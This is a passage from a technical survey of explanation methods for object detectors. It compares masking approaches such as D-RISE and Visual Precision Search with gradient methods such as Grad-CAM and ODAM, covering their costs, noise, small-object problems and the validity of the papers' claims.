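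They obtained the heatmap of the missed backpack this way, and the straps stood out in it. The detector must therefore have produced candidates that partly matched the backpack, and matched it better when the straps were visible. Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that a later step, such as the filtering, caused the miss. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (2023) applied a related masking method to a bench that the detector YOLOX had missed. The heatmap also picked out the object, but Truong, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the bench's features were too weak to affect the final decision.

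The two diagnoses need different repairs, but a heatmap of the straps fits both. An engineer can distinguish them by checking the candidate boxes for the unmasked photograph. A high-scoring backpack box that the filtering deleted would suggest a problem with the filtering, while a low-scoring one would suggest a problem with the features.

A blank heatmap would suggest that the detector never learned the relevant features, but it is hard to recognise. Once a program has rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1, even pure noise has a brightest spot. The mask weights are a better guide. If the highest weight among 5,000 masks is 0.02, there is hardly any response to explain.

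When the detector finds an object but gets the label or the box wrong, D-RISE can use the same masked images to compute one heatmap for the detector's answer and another for the right answer. Subtracting the second from the first gives a map that is positive where the wrong answer depended more on a region and negative where it depended less. Petsiuk and colleagues used this comparison to trace the stretched umbrella box to the handle. Truong and colleagues used their own method to attribute the mislabelling of a bed as a couch to the surroundings, and a badly fitting box around a dining table to the detector's reliance on the tabletop instead of the legs. These are reasonable hypotheses and easy to test. For example, if the handle stretched the umbrella's box, painting out the handle should shrink the box.

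### Average maps for a class

A single heatmap explains one detection in one image. To look for patterns across detections, Petsiuk and colleagues computed an average heatmap for each COCO class. They cropped the heatmap around every detection of that class, including some of the surroundings, resized the crops to the average size for the class, and averaged them.

For people, the upper body mattered most. For giraffes, importance was spread over the whole animal, and the average map showed a left-facing giraffe superimposed on a right-facing one. For sinks, the map was bright above the box, which the researchers traced to the tap. The average heatmap shows that covering this area tends to make the detector worse at finding the sink, whereas an average of the photographs would show only that kitchens have taps above their sinks.

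Averaging works well for the tap because it is nearly always in the same position relative to the sink, while random noise falls in different places and cancels out. A cue that moves around, such as a watermark that could be anywhere in the picture, would also cancel out. The dots in the planted-marker experiment did not, because they were always in the same corner of the box. Grouping similar heatmaps before averaging can help, although on COCO it mainly separated mirror images, such as animals facing in opposite directions.

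The averages take a lot of computing. Petsiuk and colleagues report in their supplement that they used 40,000 images for YOLOv3, with 5,000 masks each. At the speed they give for that detector, this would take about a month on one graphics processor. For the slower Faster R-CNN, they cut this to 5,000 images with 2,000 masks each.

### Settings and cost

Most of the heatmaps in the D-RISE paper use 5,000 masks on a 16 by 16 grid, with each cell visible half the time. Petsiuk and colleagues chose these values to balance computing time against how good the maps looked. On an Nvidia V100 data-centre graphics processor, one image took about 70 seconds with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN, or 14 and 34 milliseconds per masked image. These times cover all the detections in the image, because the program can compare each masked result with every target.

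Other measured times vary widely. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *G-CAME*, measured 252 seconds for YOLOX with only 4,000 masks on an older processor. In an example from the documentation for MathWorks' *drise*, a commercial version, processing 16,384 masks takes 35.5 seconds with a YOLO v2 vehicle detector. All of these times are acceptable for investigating a few failures but too long for explaining live video.

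The same random masks can be used on any image. Andres and Del Ser, in *D-CRISP*, count this as an advantage over patches that follow the contents of each picture. Reusing masks saves the time needed to generate them, but the detector still has to process every masked image.

### Noise

D-RISE heatmaps are often speckled. *Model-agnostic explainable artificial intelligence for object detection in image data* (Moradi, Yan and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to two features of random masks. They hide some pixels more often than others, and a mask usually hides relevant and irrelevant pixels together, so the heatmap assigns some of the importance to the irrelevant ones.

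The first problem, uneven coverage, is probably minor. With 5,000 masks, a pixel is visible about 2,500 times, give or take 35 (1.4%). When Truong and colleagues corrected for uneven coverage in their method, the share of the heat that fell inside the objects' boxes rose only from 12.3% to 13.4%.

Shared credit inflated cell B's score in the first four masks of the example. This effect fades as more masks are used, because every irrelevant region ends up sharing masks with the important ones about equally often. But as with any random sample, halving the noise takes about four times as many masks.

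Andres and colleagues tested the effect of the number of masks with YOLOv8 on two small sets of factory images. They erased pixels in the order the heatmap ranked them and measured how much of the detector's score for the target remained on average, so lower is better. Going from 500 masks to 5,000 reduced the result from 0.070 to 0.044 on one set and from 0.078 to 0.043 on the other. Doubling to 10,000 reduced it to 0.039 and 0.034. The default of 5,000 therefore gets most of the benefit, but the maps are still changing somewhat at that point. A faint spot that disappears when someone repeats the procedure with new masks was probably noise.

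### Small objects and the size of the patches

Nguyen and colleagues call an object tiny if its box takes up at most 0.5% of the image. In a 640 by 640 pixel image, the largest square box that qualifies is about 45 pixels wide, barely larger than one cell of the standard grid. Two traffic lights side by side received almost identical heatmaps, since most patches that hid one also hid the other. The heatmap for a surfboard also covered the person on it.

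Over more than 8,000 tiny objects, only 0.9% of the heat fell inside the box. This figure understates D-RISE's performance, because the raw sum gives some heat to every pixel, even irrelevant ones like those in cell D. But a uniform map would put up to 0.5% inside the box, so the maps did not locate tiny objects much better than a uniform map would. Truong and colleagues found the same trend, with 56% of the heat inside the box for large objects, 27% for medium-sized ones and almost none for small ones. Part of that decline occurs because a large box contains more of any map.

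A finer grid is a limited remedy because it makes each mask less likely to leave the whole object visible. If an object spans 4 cells, a mask leaves all of it visible about once in 16 tries. If a finer grid divides the same object into 16 cells, that happens about once in 65,536 tries, so 5,000 masks will probably never show it whole. Nguyen and colleagues warn that with a much finer grid the detector may find nothing. The weights are then close to zero for every mask, and the heatmap is mostly noise.

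An object is more likely to stay whole when the masks hide less of the image. If each cell has an 85% chance of being visible, as in the MathWorks example, an object covering 16 cells is fully visible in about 7% of the masks. A finer grid also needs more masks, which explains the extra speckles Petsiuk and colleagues saw when they moved from 16 by 16 cells to 30 by 30.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested *RISE* on classifiers of factory defects, using mask grids of 8, 16 and 32 cells a side. Finer grids did not consistently make the heatmaps more faithful. For three of the four networks, both finer grids did worse than the coarsest, though only slightly for one of them. The test did not vary the number of masks, so it leaves open whether finer grids would have done better with more masks.

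No single setting suits a photograph that contains both a bus and a distant traffic light. Truong and colleagues got good results from D-RISE only when they adjusted the settings for each object. This is awkward for an explanation method because the right patch size depends on the size of the features the detector uses, and the user is trying to find out what those features are.

### The choice of fill colour

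Black patches remove information from the image, but they also add dark shapes that a detector may respond to. In the seal experiment, black patches on ice often failed to suppress a detection, possibly because they looked like seals. Black patches also barely change regions that are already dark, so a heatmap can understate the importance of a black tyre on a dark road, for example.

Other fills also have drawbacks. Petsiuk and colleagues noted in 2018, when discussing how to erase pixels to test heatmaps, that a classifier may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. Blurring avoids hard outlines, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

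The edges of the patches also affect the heatmap. The original method and the MathWorks version give them soft edges. Microsoft's code enlarges the grid without blending the cells, which leaves hard edges, and a comment in the code warns that this choice makes a big difference. Two programs called D-RISE can therefore produce different heatmaps from the same detector and photograph. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that researchers who use RISE report the number, size and stride of their masks. They should also report the fill colour and the type of edge.

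### Regions that work together

A heatmap gives each region a single value, so it doesn't show how regions combine. Suppose one detector finds a bicycle whenever at least one wheel is visible, and another finds it only when both are. Each scores 1 if it finds the bicycle and 0 otherwise, and the masks hide each wheel half of the time, independently of the other. In the masks that show the front wheel, both detectors' average scores are 0.25 higher than their averages over all masks, rising from 0.75 to 1 for the first detector and from 0.25 to 0.5 for the second.

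The front wheel adds 0.25 in both cases, and the two heatmaps are the same after the average is subtracted. But covering one wheel would have no effect on the first detector and would make the second fail to detect the bicycle.

*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* addresses this with Shapley values, a tool from game theory. A region's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score when it joins different sets of other regions. The interaction between two regions is the Shapley value of one when the other is available, minus its value when the other is absent. For the front wheel, this is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 in the first detector, where the wheels are interchangeable, and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in the second, where each is useless alone. According to the paper, selecting patches by their individual values can also overlook background that helps a detection.

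D-RISE collects some of this information but discards it when it adds up the weighted masks. Anyone who keeps the individual weights can compare the weights of masks that hide one wheel with those of masks that hide both.

### Interfaces that return only final boxes

D-RISE needs no access to a detector's internals, but it needs more output than many interfaces provide. The full formula requires a probability for every class and an objectness score, and the comparison works best with candidates taken before the final filtering. Moradi and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation and designed their own method for cases where only box coordinates are available.

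Andres and colleagues had this problem with YOLOv8. Its weights are public, but its standard interface returns only the probability of the top class for each box. They did not want to modify the detector, so they dropped the cosine term and multiplied IoU by the remaining score. The shortened formula no longer checks the label, so the mislabelled candidate described earlier, with an IoU of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.9, would score 0.86 instead of 0.04. The result is closer to an explanation of why the detector found something there than of why it found a sink. Giving a score of zero to any candidate with a different label would restore a crude version of the check.

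The loss of the unfiltered candidates is harder to repair. A mask that lowers the sink's confidence to just below the interface's threshold can get a weight of zero, as though the sink had vanished. The problem is worst for objects the detector missed. The backpack's heatmap depended on weak candidates that never reached the final list, and without them nearly every mask would have had a weight of zero. The user would get the same empty heatmap whether the detector had never learned to recognise backpacks or had found this one and filtered it out.

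## Other methods that need only inputs and outputs

D-RISE covers random squares of an image, runs the detector and adds up the results. Later black-box methods mostly keep this procedure and change one part. Some replace the squares with patches that follow the shapes in the image, some use the results to calculate something else, and a few choose each new mask based on earlier ones.

### Patches that follow the picture

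A grid cell may contain half a traffic light and some of the sky behind it. Superpixels usually avoid this mixing because their edges follow changes in colour.

SODEx, from 2021, combines superpixels with LIME, a popular way of explaining classifiers. LIME hides random sets of superpixels, records the model's score each time, and fits a simple formula to the results:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_n z_n

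Here z is 1 if a superpixel is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the weight w is that superpixel's importance. LIME needs one score per image, so SODEx first converts the detector's list of boxes into a yes-or-no classification of the target object, as Truong and colleagues describe. The user sees the highest-weighted superpixels instead of a full heatmap.

The formula is a surrogate, the kind of explanation to which Rudin's objection applies most strongly. Of the two bicycle detectors in the previous section, one needs either wheel and the other needs both. An ordinary least-squares fit to the four combinations of wheels gives each wheel a weight of 0.5 for both detectors. For the first detector, the formula predicts a score of 1.25 for the whole bicycle, but the true score is 1. LIME reduces this kind of error by making masked images that resemble the original count more in the fit, but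 a sum of separate weights can't represent a rule that requires either wheel or both.

D-CLOSE, the method that Truong and colleagues used on the missed bench, divides the image five times, into 150 superpixels at the coarsest level and 2,400 at the finest. It runs the detector on 800 masked images per level, or 4,000 in total, and makes a heatmap for each level. It then combines the heatmaps from coarse to fine:

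new result = (old result + finer map) × finer map

A pixel that scores 0.8 on the coarse map and 0.1 on the finer one gets (0.8 + 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.09, while a pixel that scores 0.5 on both gets (0.5 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.5.

This step raised the share of heat inside the objects' boxes from 13.4% to 35.5%. But a faithfulness score, based on how the detector responds when pixels disappear or return in order of their heat, rose only from 87.4% to 88.1%. The combined maps are therefore much more concentrated, but hardly better at identifying the pixels the detector needs. Repeated multiplication dims weak areas more than strong ones, so it would concentrate the heat in almost any map.

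D-MFPP, by Andres and colleagues, applies D-RISE's scoring to superpixel masks at several scales. They recommend it as an alternative to D-RISE when there is time for only a few masks.

Superpixels can also make a heatmap look more precise than it is. If a heatmap follows the outline of a seal, that outline comes from the segmentation algorithm, and the detector may not use it.

### Masking from coarse to fine

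Moradi and colleagues designed BODEM for detectors that return only box coordinates. It first hides large blocks of the image to find the regions that matter, then hides smaller blocks inside those regions. Suppose an image has 16 large blocks, each of which can be split into 16 small ones, and only four of the large blocks matter. BODEM then examines 16 + 64 = 80 blocks, compared with 256 small blocks if every large block were split.

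The saving depends on the first round identifying the important regions. If a detector can recognise a bus from either half, hiding one half may have little effect, and a method that refines only the important regions could skip both halves. A method that uses only box coordinates also can't detect when a mask lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, or changes the label, without moving the box.

### Shapley values

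Kuroki and Yamasaki (2023), in *BSED*, show that D-RISE's heatmaps can change considerably with the share of the image left visible, and that the best share may depend on the object. They wanted a method that follows stated rules and needs less tuning, and chose Shapley values, introduced in the previous section. The exact definition for region i is:

a_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

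The sum covers every set S of regions that excludes i, n is the number of regions, and v(S) is the detector's score for the target when only S is visible. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the regions in S come before i if the regions appear in random order.

Suppose that a kitchen photograph has three regions. The tap alone gives the sink a score of 0.2, the basin alone gives 0.4, and the two together give 0.9. A bowl gives 0 alone or with the tap, beyond what the tap already gives, but lowers the score by 0.1 whenever the basin is visible. Each row of the table shows how much each region adds when it appears:

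| Order of appearance | Tap | Basin | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap, basin, bowl | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Tap, bowl, basin | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Basin, tap, bowl | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Basin, bowl, tap | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Bowl, tap, basin | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bowl, basin, tap | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

The averages add up to 0.8, the score for the whole photograph. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the scores for the full image and the blank one, and a region that never changes the score gets exactly zero. D-RISE's raw totals have neither property. The bowl's negative value also shows that including it lowers the sink's score on average. But Shapley values don't distinguish between the two bicycle detectors, since each wheel gets 0.5 for both.

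Three regions form only eight sets, but a realistic grid has far too many sets to test, so BSED uses a sample. It draws masks at several densities, for example with a quarter, half and three quarters of the image visible. At each density, it subtracts the average score with a region hidden from the average score with it visible, then averages these differences across densities. At a single density, this gives the same map as D-RISE with the average subtracted, apart from scale. BSED is therefore close to an average of several D-RISE maps. The user doesn't have to choose a density but still has to choose a patch size, and BSED also fills the hidden areas with black. Kuroki and Yamasaki acknowledge that approximations may not satisfy the rules exactly.

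According to Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, their later method, FSOD, avoids sampling when a user asks for an explanation by using a second network trained to produce the Shapley map directly. *FastSHAP* (2021) introduced this idea for other models, with a training procedure that doesn't require the true Shapley values. The second network produces explanations quickly, but it must be trained first, and its maps are only predictions of the detector's Shapley values.

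### Statistical dependence

D-HSIC replaces averages with a measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. Suppose the target's score is always 0.5 when a patch is visible, but is 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half when the patch is hidden. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so comparing averages gives the patch no importance. The criterion compares the full distributions of scores, so it gives the patch a positive value. But the criterion is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a patch helps or harms the detection.

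Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*, compared several methods on the text-prompted detector Grounding DINO. D-HSIC used 1,536 detector runs, compared with 5,000 for D-RISE. Insertion measures faithfulness as the detector's average score for the target as patches are returned to a blank image, most important first. On COCO photographs, D-HSIC was less faithful by this measure, scoring 0.38 to D-RISE's 0.44.

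### Visual Precision Search

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, don't use random masks at all. Their method divides the image into about 100 superpixels and ranks them one at a time. It judges any set of patches S by two scores:

clue(S) = the highest IoU × confidence when only S is visible

collaboration(S) = 1 − the highest IoU × confidence when only S is hidden

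In both, IoU is the overlap with the target box, and the confidence is for the target class. If the tap and basin alone give a best match of 0.7, and hiding them leaves a best match of 0.1, their clue score is 0.7 and their collaboration score is 0.9. The method adds the two scores to get 1.6.

The collaboration score is meant to catch patches that matter only together with others. For the detector that needs both wheels, the front wheel alone has a clue score of 0 and a collaboration score of 1. For the detector that needs either wheel, these scores are reversed. Together, the scores distinguish the two detectors, which D-RISE, a plain linear surrogate and Shapley values cannot do. But the search uses only their sum, which is 1 for both detectors.

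The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best immediate step and never undoes it. It first tries each patch alone and keeps the one with the highest total. Then it tries adding each remaining patch to those already kept, keeps the best, and repeats until it has ranked them all.

To turn the ranking into a heatmap, the method gives the first patch the highest value. Each later patch gets the previous patch's value minus the size of the change in the total when it was added. The resulting heatmap can be misleading. With either bicycle detector, the first wheel raises the total from 0 to 1, the second raises it to 2, and the background adds nothing. The second wheel therefore gets a value 1 below the first, and the background patches that follow get that same value. The ranking correctly puts both wheels first, but the heatmap makes the second wheel look as irrelevant as the background.

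### What the search costs

Ranking 100 patches takes 100 trials in the first round, 99 in the second and so on:

100 + 99 + … + 1 = (100 × 101) / 2 = 5,050

Each trial runs the detector twice, once with only the set visible and once with only the set hidden, for a total of 10,100 runs. Chen and colleagues give a formula that omits the second run and comes to 5,050, but Gu and colleagues report 10,100. With 50 patches, the same calculation gives 2,550 runs, and they measured an average of 2,549 on COCO.

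Chen and colleagues plot running times on an RTX 3090 graphics card and note that these times rise rapidly with the number of patches. At the speeds Petsiuk and colleagues measured on their own hardware, 10,100 runs would take about 2 minutes and 20 seconds with YOLOv3 and nearly 6 minutes with Faster R-CNN. In both cases, that is twice as long as D-RISE would take with 5,000 masks.

The difference is much greater for an image with many objects. D-RISE can use the same masked images for every detection, but each step of the search depends on the detection being explained, so explaining ten detections would take about 101,000 runs with the search and still 5,000 with D-RISE.

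### Gains over D-RISE

On Grounding DINO, the search scored 0.546 on insertion for COCO photographs, 23.7% higher than D-RISE's 0.441. The improvement was 20.1% on RefCOCO, where a phrase identifies one object, and 31.6% on rare classes from the LVIS dataset. Deletion removes the most important patches first, so a lower score is better. The COCO results were closer on this measure, at 0.0375 for the search and 0.0402 for D-RISE.

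Chen and colleagues also tested Florence-2, which outputs labels and coordinates as text without confidence scores, so the search had to rely on IoU alone. Their abstract reports faithfulness gains of 50.7% and 66.9% for this model, but these are for deletion, whereas the abstract's figures for Grounding DINO are for insertion. Florence-2's insertion gains were only 3.8% and 6.1%. The introduction gives the 50.7% gain as 102.9%, apparently by dividing the same difference by the smaller of the two scores.

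Some of the method's advantage arises because its search chooses patches partly to raise the clue score, which the insertion test averages as patches are restored. The clue and collaboration scores each mainly help with the test they resemble. When Chen and colleagues used the clue score alone, insertion stayed high at 0.537, but deletion worsened to 0.080. With the collaboration score alone, deletion was still good at 0.038, but insertion fell to 0.363.

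The results are still useful because they show that the detector can recover an object from fewer patches than D-RISE's ranking suggests. With 50 patches, the search scored 0.52 on insertion and used about half as many runs as D-RISE.

It works best with the low-confidence boxes that many interfaces discard. Removing boxes with a confidence below 0.35 lowered insertion from 0.546 to 0.486.

### Misclassified and missed objects

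To explain an error, the user gives the search the correct box and label. The search then ranks the patches, and the evaluators check whether the detector ever identifies and locates the object correctly as the patches are restored. If it does, they suspect that the patches still hidden at that point caused the error.

This worked for 69.7% of misclassified COCO objects, compared with 50.3% using D-RISE's rankings. It worked for 41.3% of objects the detector had missed, compared with 26.9% using D-RISE's. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the misclassifications to the background, and some of the misses to surroundings such as a corkboard or to similar objects nearby.

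Grad-CAM did badly on the other tests, but its rankings also corrected 38% of the misclassifications and 16% of the misses. Many errors evidently disappear under several kinds of masking, so a correction doesn't prove that the search has found the cause. An engineer could check a suspected cause by changing only those patches, for example by replacing the corkboard with a plain wall.

The failures are also ambiguous. The search never recovered 59% of the missed objects, perhaps because the detector had not learned the necessary features or because the search made a poor choice early on.

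### Does the guarantee hold?

Chen and colleagues support their method with a theorem. The total score has diminishing returns if a patch never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. If this holds and adding a patch never lowers the score, a classic result guarantees that a greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of any given size.

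Patches that matter only in combination seem to break the first condition. Suppose a detector finds a bicycle only when the front wheel, the rear wheel and the frame are all visible. The first part raises the total by 1, because hiding it destroys the detection. The second adds nothing. The third adds 1, because the detector can now find the bicycle from these three parts alone. The gains are 1, 0 and 1, so they don't keep diminishing.

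The problem is not limited to unusual detectors. *PhaseWin*, a 2026 paper from an overlapping team, proves that this kind of score can have diminishing returns only if every patch adds a fixed amount regardless of the others. The reason is a symmetry between the two scores. Write G for the best match with a given part of the image visible. Adding a patch to a blank image changes the total by:

[G(patch) − G(blank)] + [G(full image) − G(full image without the patch)]

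Adding a patch last, to an otherwise complete image, changes the total by exactly as much as adding it first. If the gain also never rises as the set grows, it must stay constant. The search would then be unnecessary, because the first round of 100 trials would already give the right ranking.

The original proof reaches a different conclusion because it assumes that each patch contributes usefully and that the detector responds less to new evidence as evidence accumulates. The second assumption is close to the claim being proved. Without the theorem, the measured results remain valid, but nothing guarantees similar results on other images.

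### A faster search

Gu and colleagues reduce the number of model runs by not retesting every patch in every round. Their method, PhaseWin, tests all the remaining patches once and keeps the best. It then discards patches whose gains were tiny compared with the best one's, retests a small group of the most promising patches, and leaves the rest for a later round. With 50 patches on COCO, it used 537 runs instead of 2,549 and scored 0.479 on insertion instead of 0.520.

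The 2025 paper claims that its method keeps over 95% of the greedy search's faithfulness with about 20% of the computing. Measured by insertion, the method kept over 95% on RefCOCO but only 90% to 94% on COCO and LVIS. The 2026 paper reports much smaller savings with Florence-2, where its method needed 2,184 runs on COCO instead of 2,548.

The 2025 version still relied on diminishing returns. The 2026 version instead assumes that patches form groups, and that once one patch in a group is visible, the others add very little. This assumption conflicts with the same symmetry. A patch from a group of two would add a lot to a blank image, but almost nothing to an otherwise complete image, which already shows its partner. The score makes those two gains equal. The case for the faster search therefore also depends on its measured results.

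### A set of pixels that is enough

*You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) produces a set of pixels for each object instead of a heatmap. The set is sufficient, meaning that the detector still gives the object the same label when the rest of the image is blank.

Their tool, ANON-ReX, extends ReX. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) bases ReX on a formal theory of causes. ReX divides an image into parts and gives each part a degree of responsibility. A part that is sufficient by itself has a responsibility of 1. If the smallest sufficient set containing a part has five parts, that part's responsibility is 1/5.

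ANON-ReX divides every bounding box into parts and tests all the boxes together. For example, one masked image might show the upper left quarter of every object and the next the upper right quarter. If no single part is enough for some object, the tool tries pairs, then larger combinations. When it finds a combination that is enough, it discards the rest of that box and divides the parts it kept further. It repeats this with different random divisions and averages the results. Finally, it reveals the pixels in each box from the highest responsibility to the lowest until the detector returns the original label.

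For images with ten objects, ANON-ReX needed an average of 271 YOLO runs, while running ReX separately on each object needed 2,071. With 20 objects, the averages were 321 and 3,864. Kelly and colleagues describe the improvement as at least tenfold, but only the 20-object result for YOLO is that large. For Faster R-CNN, the number of runs fell by a factor of about three with ten objects and six with 20. Kelly and colleagues also suggest that the tool could work in real time, though 271 runs at 14 milliseconds each would take nearly four seconds.

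The shortcuts make the sets larger than those from ReX, by 21% for YOLO and 53% for Faster R-CNN. They also affect which set the user sees. The explanation for one detected person was a foot, because the tool happened to find that combination first.

A more serious limitation is that ANON-ReX looks only inside the bounding box. Kelly and colleagues assume that the box contains all the information needed for the label, but the tap above the sink and the blue dot beside the hydrant suggest otherwise. ANON-ReX cannot include the tap in its explanation of a sink, however much the detector relied on it.

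### Sufficient is not the same as important

A heatmap estimates how much each region affects the score, usually on average over many masks. A sufficient set is a set of pixels from which the detector produced a certain result. For the detector that needs either wheel, the front wheel is sufficient but not necessary, since the rear wheel would also be enough. For the detector that needs both, each wheel is necessary but not sufficient. The clue and collaboration scores are graded versions of sufficiency and necessity.

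Sufficient sets are rarely unique. Kelly and colleagues show three sufficient sets for apples, including one with only the upper curve. The detector may still use pixels outside a sufficient set when it processes the full photograph, so a sufficient patch of apple doesn't show whether the detection also depends on the background.

A sufficient set may also preserve less of the detection than it seems to. ANON-ReX checks the label but not the confidence, so a set could pass even if confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.30. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to compare image classifiers, notes that a classifier's confidence on these sets can be very low, and that the sets are only approximately minimal because finding an exactly minimal one is impractical. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) adds a confidence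 requirement for classifiers. Detectors would also need a requirement that the box stay in place.

The blank background also affects whether the chosen pixels are enough to produce the label. A wheel that is enough on a black background might not be enough in a photograph of a pram. Logic-based explanations use a stricter definition, under which the chosen pixels must produce the same label whatever the other pixels contain.

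### Comparing access, cost and output

The table gives the number of detector runs in the configurations described above. The methods with masks fixed in advance can reuse their runs for every object in an image, while Visual Precision Search and PhaseWin need new runs for each object.

| Method | Detector output needed | Detector runs | Form of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | Boxes, all class probabilities, objectness if available | 5,000 per image | Heatmap |
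| SODEx | Boxes, labels and scores | Chosen by the user | Most important superpixels |
| D-CLOSE | Same as D-RISE | 4,000 per image | Heatmap combined from five levels |
| D-MFPP | Same as D-RISE | Chosen by the user; suited to small numbers | Heatmap |
| BODEM | Box coordinates only | Depends on the number of levels and masks | Heatmap |
| BSED | Boxes and class probabilities | One per mask, at several densities | Heatmap with positive and negative values |
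| FSOD | Detector outputs for training the second network | No sampling after training | Heatmap of estimated Shapley values |
| D-HSIC | Same as D-RISE | 1,536 per image | Heatmap without negative values |
| Visual Precision Search | Boxes and scores for the target class, preferably unfiltered | 10,100 per object with 100 patches; about 2,550 with 50 | Ranking of patches, shown as a heatmap |
| PhaseWin | Same as Visual Precision Search | About 2,850 per object with 100 patches; about 540 with 50 (Grounding DINO, COCO) | Ranking of patches, shown as a heatmap |
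| ANON-ReX | Boxes and labels | 271 for ten objects together (YOLO) | One sufficient set of pixels per object |

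## Methods that read a detector's gradients and attention

Someone who has a detector's weights can calculate an explanation from a single run. Most black-box methods need hundreds or thousands of runs, because they can find out what matters to the detector only by changing the image. The gradients that training software calculates to adjust the weights can also be used to explain a detection. Transformer detectors provide a second source of information, because they compute attention weights for every image.

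### Plain gradients

To make the simplest gradient map, the software starts from one output, such as the score for "sink", and works backwards through the layers to find how much that score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. *ODSmoothGrad* (Gwon and Howell, 2023) describes the usual last step, which ignores the sign of each gradient and keeps the largest of a pixel's three gradients, one for each colour.

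Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, so they can disagree with masking, which measures the effect of removing a region. If a detector is almost certain of a sink, brightening the tap a little may leave the score at 0.99, even if covering the tap would lower it to 0.60. Gradient maps are also speckled. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) report in *Grad-CAM* that a classifier's gradient maps for different classes look nearly identical, even for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph that contains both animals.

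### Why Grad-CAM highlights every object of a class

Grad-CAM applies gradients to a feature map deep in the network instead of to the pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its features tend to represent meaningful things, such as parts of objects, but still have positions in the image. The method has two steps:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂Y/∂A_k(i, j)

H(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

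Y is the score to explain, A_k(i, j) is the strength of feature k in cell (i, j), and Z is the number of cells. The first step averages a feature's gradients over the whole image to get one weight, α_k. The second step adds up the weighted features in each cell and discards negative totals, which are more likely to belong to other classes. The result is coarse (14 by 14 cells in one of the paper's networks), so the software enlarges it to fit the photograph.

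Averaging gradients across a feature map suits a classifier, because a dog anywhere in the picture supports the label "dog". In a detector, averaging loses the information about which object a detection depends on. Suppose a feature map has four cells, and one feature has a strength of 5 in the left-hand person's cell, 5 in the right-hand person's cell, and 0 in the others. The score for the left-hand detection has a gradient of 0.8 in the left-hand person's cell and 0 elsewhere. The average gradient is 0.2, so both people's cells get 0.2 × 5 = 1, even though the gradient was nonzero only in the left-hand person's cell.

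In some versions of YOLO, one can work out exactly what the map shows. Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining YOLO*, used a small YOLOv3 whose last layer computes the scores in each cell from the features in that cell alone:

Y(i, j) = Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j) + b

For a detection in one cell, the gradient is w_k in that cell and zero in all the others. The average is therefore w_k/Z, and the heatmap becomes:

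H(i, j) = max(0, [Y(i, j) − b] / Z)

This map is the network's "person" score in every cell, shifted and rescaled. Two people whose boxes come from the same part of the last layer get the same map.

The experiments of Kirchknopf and colleagues fit this derivation. On street photographs, the map for one person's class probability highlighted most of the people, and the map for the objectness score highlighted everything the network identified as a possible object.

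They also found that a heatmap's colour scale can mislead. Their detector wrongly detected white lettering on a red poster as a truck. The heatmap was bright, suggesting high confidence, because the software had stretched that map to use the full range of colours. When they used one scale for the whole dataset, the map was faint, which matched the detector's low confidence.

These problems matter for studies that use Grad-CAM to look for shortcuts. *A Comparative Study of YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 Performance in Underwater Vision Tasks* (2025) takes Grad-CAM maps of coral as evidence that the detectors use spurious features. It also attributes the contradiction between the maps and the accuracy scores to Grad-CAM's poor fit with YOLO. That explanation weakens the evidence for spurious features, since heat away from a coral may have nothing to do with its detection.

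EigenCam, a related method that uses no gradients, has a similar problem. Kelly and colleagues found that on average 30.5% of the pixels it highlighted fell outside YOLO's boxes, and that it highlighted almost all of a photograph of bottles. Highlighting outside a box isn't always an error, as the tap above the sink shows, but a map that covers nearly the whole image is of very little help in identifying which parts led to a detection.

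### ODAM

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, leave each gradient where it is:

w_k(i, j) = Φ[∂Y/∂A_k](i, j)

H(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k(i, j) A_k(i, j))

Φ is a slight blur that reduces speckling, and its width depends on the size of the detected object. Without the blur, the left-hand person in the example gets 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the right-hand person gets 0 × 5 = 0.

Y can be any number that the detector computes smoothly from the image, so ODAM makes one map for the class score and one for each of the four box coordinates, whereas D-RISE normally combines the label and the box in one score. In the examples Zhao and Chan examined, the class score depended mostly on the middle of the object and the coordinates on its outer parts. Separate maps help diagnose bad boxes. When a detector misplaced the right edge of a surfboard's box, the map for that edge highlighted a person's leg in one photograph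 and the horizon in another.

Zhao and Chan compared the methods on COCO objects that the one-stage detector FCOS located very accurately (IoU above 0.9). Insertion and deletion scores are on a scale of 0 to 100 here. The last row comes from a separate test on crowded photographs, in which people saw a heatmap and drew a box around the person they thought the detector had found.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM |
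|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 36.8 | 43.4 | 50.3 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 92.8 | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Heat inside the object's box | 21% | 17% | 73% |
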